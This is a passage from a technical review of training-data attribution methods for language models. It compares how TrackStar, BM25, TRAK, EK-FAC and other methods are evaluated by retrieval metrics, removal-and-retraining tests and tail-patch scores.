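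Their gradient score may also depend on shared words. It uses only the gradient for the model's input embeddings, the table with one row of numbers per token. If the model uses a separate table to produce its output, a row has a nonzero gradient only if its token appears in the text, so two texts with no tokens in common would score zero, whatever they mean. TrackStar leaves out the input embeddings.

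The shortlist limits every method that follows it. Let $a$ be the share of queries for which the shortlist contains at least one true proponent. For the other queries, no reordering can bring a true proponent into the results, so

$$\text{MRR}\le a\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{Recall@10}\le a$$

where Recall@10 is the share of queries with a true proponent in the top ten. If the shortlist has only ten documents, Recall@10 equals $a$ for any order. In the search of C4, BM25 put a true proponent in the top ten for 84.5% of queries, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. If TrackStar had only reordered BM25's top ten, its Recall@10 would have been 84.5%, and so would that of a method that shuffled them at random. A score of this kind is mostly a measure of BM25.

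The MRR would still depend on the second method, but it would not reflect that method's worst errors, because the long, repetitive pages that gradient-based methods often return would rarely reach the shortlist. The shortlist would also remove texts that only a gradient-based method would find. For example, TrackStar's top result for the origin of Disneyland's name was a page about how Gerlaw City got its name. That page shares only common words with the query, so BM25 would rank thousands of pages about Disneyland above it. If the page did help the model, a study with a BM25 shortlist could not detect that.

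A longer shortlist excludes fewer documents, and the compute required grows only in proportion to its length. Researchers could report results for several lengths. If the top-ranked documents keep changing as the shortlist grows from 100 to 10,000 documents, the results still depend on its length.

### Random samples

A random sample of the corpus is not skewed toward texts that resemble the query. According to Chang and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used a small part of the corpus in their study of how pretraining data supports reasoning.

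Any document outside the sample is lost, and for a particular fact that usually means most of the evidence. Suppose a researcher scores 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining documents, or about three million. The chance that the sample contains at least one of $m$ documents that state a fact is $1-0.999^m$:

| Documents that state the fact | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
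| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

A sample can therefore show what kinds of documents tend to influence the model, or trace facts that appear in thousands of places, but it can't find the source of a rare fact. Like a small candidate pool, it also inflates scores, because a document that ranks fifth in the sample would rank around 5,000th in the whole corpus.

Samples would be more useful combined with exact matching. A researcher could use a string search to find documents that state the fact, add them to a random sample and count how many sampled documents outscore them. This would estimate their rank in the full corpus without a full index. The estimate is reliable only for poor ranks, though. If none of three million random documents outscores the true proponent, the share of documents in the corpus that do could still be as high as one in a million (the 95% upper limit).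 In OLMo 2's corpus, that would be about 3,000 documents, enough to push the true proponent far out of the top ten.

### Searching one source

A researcher can also search one part of the corpus completely. Bao and colleagues did this for dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following model fine-tuned from Pythia-2.8b. They searched only the Wikipedia part of its pretraining data, the Pile, again after using embeddings to choose candidates.

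Their method accounts for the fact that the model learned in two stages, first from the Pile and then from instructions. The score of a pretraining text $z$ for a query $q$ is

$$s(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where "pt" marks the pretrained model and "ft" the fine-tuned one. From right to left, the formula estimates how the text changed the pretrained parameters, how much of that change survived fine-tuning, and how the result affects the answer. The constant $\alpha$ expresses the assumption that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to where they started. Bao and colleagues checked this for two pairs of models, including Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b, and found that the parameters had moved by at most 8% of their overall size.

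In one example, dolly-v2-3b was asked where fortune cookies originated and answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score was about fortune cookies, and it says that they are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. Bao and colleagues point out that the article is highly relevant although the answer is wrong.

The article is useful for checking the model's answer, since a reader would see the mistake, but it is doubtful as an explanation because it contradicts that answer. The model may have built its answer on the article's statement that Chinese restaurants often serve the cookies, or the claim may have appeared elsewhere in its training data.

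Restricting the search to Wikipedia makes the task easier for methods that match topics. Wikipedia usually has one main article per subject, which names the subject in its title and first sentence. A word search or an embedding method would very likely find the fortune cookie article too, without using the model. Gradient-based methods would help more where many pages cover the same subject and disagree, as on the open web. The search also could not have returned a page from the Pile's 21 other datasets, even if the model learned from that page that fortune cookies come from China.

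## Judging methods by their effect on the model

The fortune cookie article's top rank doesn't show whether the article contributed to the model's answer. To find out, a researcher has to change what the model trains on and measure how the answer changes. By this measure, several methods outperform BM25 even though they are worse at finding texts that state a fact. When the fine-tuning set is small, researchers can remove a method's top-ranked texts and retrain the model. Retraining on a corpus the size of C4 takes too much compute, so they instead take one extra training step on each top-ranked text.

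### Why the yardsticks disagree

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to three different queries with a probability of 0.80. The table shows one text for each query, with invented effects:

| Text | States the fact? | Probability after one more training step on the text | Probability after retraining without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only page in the corpus that states the fact | Yes | 0.81 | 0.10 |
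| One of 500 pages that state the fact | Yes | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A page about similar places that never names the subject | No | 0.83 | 0.79 |

MRR and recall reward retrieving the two pages that state a fact. Retraining identifies the page that no other text could replace. The extra training step ranks the page that doesn't state the fact highest, perhaps because the model has already learned what the other two contain. BM25 would find the two pages that name the subject, while a gradient-based method may prefer the third, as TrackStar did when it retrieved a page about Gerlaw City for the Disneyland query.

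The second row also shows that the usefulness of removal as a test depends on the pool, because a method must be able to remove most of the evidence for a fact. This is possible in a fine-tuning set with a few hundred statements of the fact. In C4, many facts have thousands of relevant passages, so removing ten would change little whichever method chose them.

### Removing texts and training again

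Park and colleagues ran the first removal test on the Wikipedia benchmark. They took 50 facts that mT5-small got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and made three reduced copies of the training set of 1.56 million examples. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on each copy and averaged the accuracy of eight models:

| Examples removed | Number removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
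|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| Every labelled true proponent | 10,780 | 12% |

Even with every labelled statement removed, the models still answered 88% of the questions correctly. TRAK's set was two-thirds larger than the set of labelled proponents, which gave it an advantage. But BM25's set was larger still and had the smallest effect, so the number of examples can't explain the result.

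The baseline is less reliable. Park and colleagues assumed 100% accuracy with nothing removed, because they had chosen facts that the fine-tuned model answered correctly. But a model retrained on the same data answers some of those facts incorrectly by chance. When Yu and colleagues later reran the test, models retrained on the full data answered only 86% of such facts correctly. Some or all of the 10% and 12% drops may therefore come from retraining itself. If retraining alone lowered accuracy by no more than the 10 points lost with BM25's set, TRAK's removals still account for at least 24 of the 34 points lost with its set.

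The choice of facts may explain why the labelled statements had so little effect. Both studies checked only the pretrained model's top answer, a looser filter than the top-three rule of Akyürek and colleagues. A model whose second guess was right needs only a small change to answer correctly, and training on texts about other subjects could produce it.

TRAK's retrieval and removal tests differed in candidate pool as well as metric. Its low MRR came from pools with 300 distractors, but the 500 texts per fact for the removal test evidently came from the whole training set, since a typical pool holds fewer than 500 texts. TRAK's poor retrieval score and good removal score therefore come from two different searches.

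### A rerun with equal budgets

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of model and tighter controls:

1. They fine-tuned mT5-small for 60,000 steps, which raised its accuracy on the benchmark's queries from 10.7% to 33.7% and left 8,437 new facts.
2. They drew 50 of these facts at random, from those that the model already answered correctly halfway through training, so that none was a late fluke.
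3. Each method ranked the whole training set for each fact. The researchers removed each fact's next-ranked example in turn until they had removed exactly 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 examples. The largest number equals the number of true proponents for the 50 facts.
4. They retrained the model eight times for each gradient-based removal set, and eight times with nothing removed. BM25 and the labelled proponents got one to three runs per set.
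5. They reported the accuracy with nothing removed minus the accuracy after removal, for the same random seeds.

The table gives the drop in percentage points. "Repaired" methods used negative log-odds gradients, and the repaired EK-FAC and dot product also used top-token scoring. TRAK has no token scores to select from because its projection mixes all the tokens. The last two columns are for the largest removal.

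| Method that chose the removals | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Share of true proponents removed | Drop on other new facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, repaired | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, repaired | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
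| Gradient dot product, repaired | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Labelled proponents | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

BM25 removed 76% of the true proponents and lowered accuracy by 15 points, while the repaired EK-FAC removed only 28% of the proponents but lowered accuracy by 46 points. Most of EK-FAC's improvement came from changing the loss, which increased the drop from 30 to 44 points, and top-token scoring added another two.

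The published version of TRAK produced a drop of only 8 points here, compared with the 34 that Park and colleagues reported in the original study. This is about the same as the drop from removing the labelled proponents, and less than BM25's 15. Yu and colleagues present their results as agreeing with the earlier study, but this holds only for the repaired TRAK. Their test used one model instead of averaging over ten, excluded the format markers around each answer, removed fewer examples and used the stricter baseline. They don't report which of these changes made TRAK lose its lead.

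The last column shows that the gradient-based methods also removed texts that support other facts. Removing the texts that the repaired EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy by 13.9 points on 5,797 other new facts that share a relation with one of the 50, such as a place of work or an official language. Accuracy on facts with unrelated relations changed by at most four points. Some of the removed texts had probably taught the model what kind of answer a relation takes, for example that "used to work in" is followed by a city, and so influenced the answer without being its source in the usual sense.

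Subtracting the drop on the other facts, as a rough correction, leaves 32 points for EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the labelled proponents, so the order doesn't change. But with 50 facts, each fact accounts for two points, and the published error margins cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of facts.

### The retraining tests in *DATE-LM*

*DATE-LM* applies the removal test to its swapped-answer facts. For each swapped entity, it removes the ten texts that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, and counts how often the model still gives the false answer to queries that it had answered falsely every time. Lower is better:

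| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 1.0% | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| Embeddings from the model | 20.2% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| LESS | 23.0% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| BM25 | 27.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Gradient dot product | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| EK-FAC | – | 14.8% | 15.5% |
| DataInf | – | 19.4% | 15.5% |

The gradient cosine is best or nearly best with every model, and its result on Llama-3.1-8B is striking. The benchmark's general claim that attribution methods beat the baselines is again too broad, because the dot product did worse than BM25 with both Llama models, and embeddings beat LESS with the largest model.

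The table lacks a necessary control, a model retrained with nothing removed. Each query has about 60 labelled texts, so removing ten leaves most of the evidence in place. Yet the rate fell from 100% to 33% or lower for every method. Retraining alone probably changed many of the answers, as it did in the test by Yu and colleagues. The false answers may already have been easy to change, since Pythia-1B gave them for only 9.1% of the held-out prompts.

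*DATE-LM* also ran the test on its unaltered Wikipedia sentences. With Llama-3.1-8B, LESS had an MRR of 0.010, against 0.850 for BM25, so it found almost none of the labelled texts. Yet the retrained model answered 29.3% of questions correctly after removing LESS's picks and 39.3% after removing BM25's, where a lower score again means that the removed texts mattered more. The order was the same for the two smaller models. The test had no randomly chosen removals for comparison, so some of LESS's advantage could come from removing more distinct texts. If the test removed ten texts per query, it could have removed up to 2,850 of the 6,708.

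### The tail-patch score

Removal is out of reach for a model trained on a whole web corpus. The 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues trained for 187,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, and every removal set would need another run like it. They therefore measure what a text would add to the finished model:

1. Take the ten texts that a method ranks highest for a query.
2. Load the final model and record the probability it gives the correct answer.
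3. Train for one step on a single one of those texts, with the same settings as in pretraining.
4. Record how much the probability of the answer has changed.
5. Return to the final model, repeat with the other nine texts, and average the ten changes.
6. Average the result over all queries.

For 5,415 queries, this takes 54,150 steps on one text each. The original training run processed about 191 million sequences, roughly 3,500 times as many.

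The scores are changes in probability, so +0.90% would take an answer from 50% to 50.9%:

| Method | 19.6 million T-REx sentences | 365 million C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +2.11% |
| Gradient cosine, with optimizer correction | +0.71% | +1.95% |
| Labelled sentences | +0.52% | – |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.83% |
| Gradient dot product | +0.35% | +0.04% |
| Gecko | +0.31% | +0.54% |
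| TRAK | −0.02% | – |

(The dot product includes the optimizer correction for C4 but not for T-REx.)

The passages TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability 2.2 times as much as BM25's on the T-REx sentences and 2.5 times as much on C4, although BM25 had a far higher MRR in both searches. TrackStar's passages also raised it more than the labelled sentences, which state the fact by definition. The plain dot product rarely found a supporting T-REx sentence, yet its passages had slightly more effect on the model than those from Gecko, the best retriever of supporting sentences there.

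Corrections that improve retrieval don't always improve influence as much. Adjusting the Hessian to the queries raised TrackStar's MRR on the T-REx sentences by 0.070 but its tail-patch score only from +0.87% to +0.90%. The wording of the prompts mattered less than the choice of method. Across the three sets of templates, TrackStar always came first, scoring between +0.79% and +1.16%, while BM25 scored between +0.22% and +0.57%.

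A larger candidate pool can raise a method's tail-patch score because it gives the method more texts to choose from, including some that would move the model further, whereas added distractors can only push a labelled text down the ranking. TrackStar's tail-patch score more than doubled from the T-REx sentences to C4, while its MRR fell slightly. C4 passages are also much longer than single sentences, and the model had trained on them, so pool size may not be the only cause.

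### Adding a text is not the same as removing it

The tail-patch score starts from a finished model and removes nothing from its past. It therefore measures what the model could still learn from a text, which may differ greatly from what it did learn. A short derivation shows how much depends on the model's current confidence. Let $p$ be the probability of a one-word answer and $L=-\log p$ the loss on the query. To a first approximation, a training step on text $z$ changes the probability by

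$$\Delta p\;\approx\;-p\,\Delta L\;\approx\;\eta\,p\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}D\,\nabla L(z)\;=\;\eta\,p(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}(q)^{\top}D\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ is the optimizer's rescaling of each parameter and $L_{\text{NLO}}$ is the negative log-odds loss. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p=0.99$, so the same text can appear 25 times as influential for a half-known fact as for a well-known one. The average over queries is mostly an average over facts that the model half knows.

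Chang and colleagues found this pattern when they split the T-REx results by whether the model already answered correctly:

| Method | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |
| Labelled sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |

The labelled sentences did about half as well as TrackStar's picks on facts the model knew and more than three-quarters as well on facts it didn't. One would expect this if the model had already learned what such sentences contain about the facts it knows. A low tail-patch score for a sentence that states a known fact is therefore weak evidence that sentences like it didn't teach the model that fact.

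Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a text, giving it more weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different changes with different effects, so "an estimate for one action does not license another". They add that a text that helped form an ability may be of little use once the model has it. Chang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe the tail-patch score as an estimate of what a text adds, and used it because retraining would have taken too much compute.

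### Other weaknesses of the tail-patch score

The average over ten texts hides how the effect is spread. One text that raises the probability by nine points and nine that do nothing would score the same as ten that each raise it by 0.9. The appendix of Chang and colleagues gives the scores on T-REx sentences for shorter lists:

| Texts averaged | TrackStar | Labelled sentences | BM25 | Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
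| Top 1 | +1.90% | +0.89% | +0.81% | +0.94% |
| Top 3 | +1.40% | +0.71% | +0.59% | +0.59% |
| Top 5 | +1.18% | +0.61% | +0.50% | +0.45% |
| Top 10 | +0.90% | +0.52% | +0.41% | +0.31% |

TrackStar has the largest effect at every list length. The last two rows imply that the texts it ranks sixth to tenth raise the probability by about 0.62% each, still more than the average for the labelled sentences. Gecko's top result has more effect than BM25's, but its lower-ranked results have less, so the order of the two methods depends on the length of the list.

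Because the test uses each text alone, it also doesn't measure the combined effect of the ten. Ten near-copies of one page would each receive full credit, although training on all of them would probably have much less than ten times the effect of training on one. A step on a single text also gives that text far more weight than it had in pretraining, where each step included 1,023 other sequences.

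A more serious concern is that the test may be circular. TrackStar ranks texts by how well their gradients match the query's, and the tail-patch score measures the effect of a step along such a gradient. BM25 and Gecko choose texts without gradients, so the test may favor TrackStar by design. But if the test merely rewarded a match to the formula for $\Delta p$ above, the unnormalized dot product should score highest, because it is closest to that formula. On C4 it scored +0.04%, against +1.95% for the cosine. Chang and colleagues were surprised that normalization helped, because the test doesn't penalize a text for changing the model's other predictions. They concluded that normalization removes noise. Another possible reason is that their optimizer, Adafactor, limits the size of each update, so a text with a huge gradient can't move the model in proportion. They don't test this.

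The outcome was therefore not fixed in advance, but it would be more convincing if retraining confirmed it. The removal tests above support gradient-based methods in general, but they did not include TrackStar. When Li and colleagues tested TrackStar on GPT-2, its predictions agreed only weakly with the results of retraining.

Finally, the tail-patch score measures only the probability of the right answer to one question, so a page that made the model more likely to answer "English" to every question about a language would score well on every query where "English" is correct. The removal test by Yu and colleagues caught this kind of side effect by also measuring other facts with the same relation, but the tail-patch score has no such check.

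The score is also based on the benchmark's answer, even when the model gives a different one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* also compares TrackStar, BM25 and Gecko by change in probability, but it traces the model's own sentences. Its comparison therefore covers the model's mistakes and needs no labels.

### The gap narrows in larger models

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, and measured TrackStar's MRR on the T-REx sentences at several points in training. MRR rose with model size and with training, meaning that the texts TrackStar identifies as influential state the fact more often in more capable models. The researchers take this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that state a fact and less on loose associations.

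The trend appeared despite two effects that should have lowered the larger models' scores. Larger models answer more of the prompts correctly (accuracy on the full set rose from 16.3% to 28.0% to 32.4%), which should increase saturation. Compression also discards more information for larger models. If all three models used the standard projection to 65,536 numbers, each stored number represented about 2,300 parameters in the smallest model and 122,000 in the largest.

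The larger models may learn facts more directly, or their gradients may just give a cleaner signal, making the relevant sentences easier for TrackStar to find without any change in how the models learned. Higher MRR on Wikipedia sentences can't separate these explanations, because the model may never have trained on those sentences. The two measures also still differ widely at the largest size, where the examples TrackStar retrieved affected the model more than the labelled sentences did. Three models trained on one corpus are too few to show whether this gap would close at the scale of current commercial models.

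### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

In a November 2026 position paper that reports no new experiments, Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data. They say a list of influential documents is useful only for the model it came from, whereas an explanation of why those documents helped could become a rule for selecting new text. They propose testing such rules on text that wasn't used to find them and comparing them with simpler selection methods, such as classifiers, at equal total compute. Their position fails if the rules don't outperform the simpler methods.

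The total compute would include the compute used to discover a rule, so a rule derived from the C4 index would have to beat a simpler rule combined with about half a training run of extra compute.

The paper's main example is work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on one billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, chosen by their individual scores, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Removing whole documents worked poorly because most of the text in them was harmless. A removal test on whole web pages could similarly underrate a fact-tracing method, because a page that states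 one fact also supports many others.

Judging methods by their effect on the model suits a developer who is preparing the next training run. It suits fact tracing less well, because someone who asks why a model said that fortune cookies come from China is asking about training that has already happened. Matlin and colleagues list "Which data contributed?" and "Does the candidate data change help?" as separate questions that need separate evidence. A method could trace an answer to the right page without giving any guidance on what to train on next, or produce a useful rule for selecting data while naming the wrong page for most individual facts.
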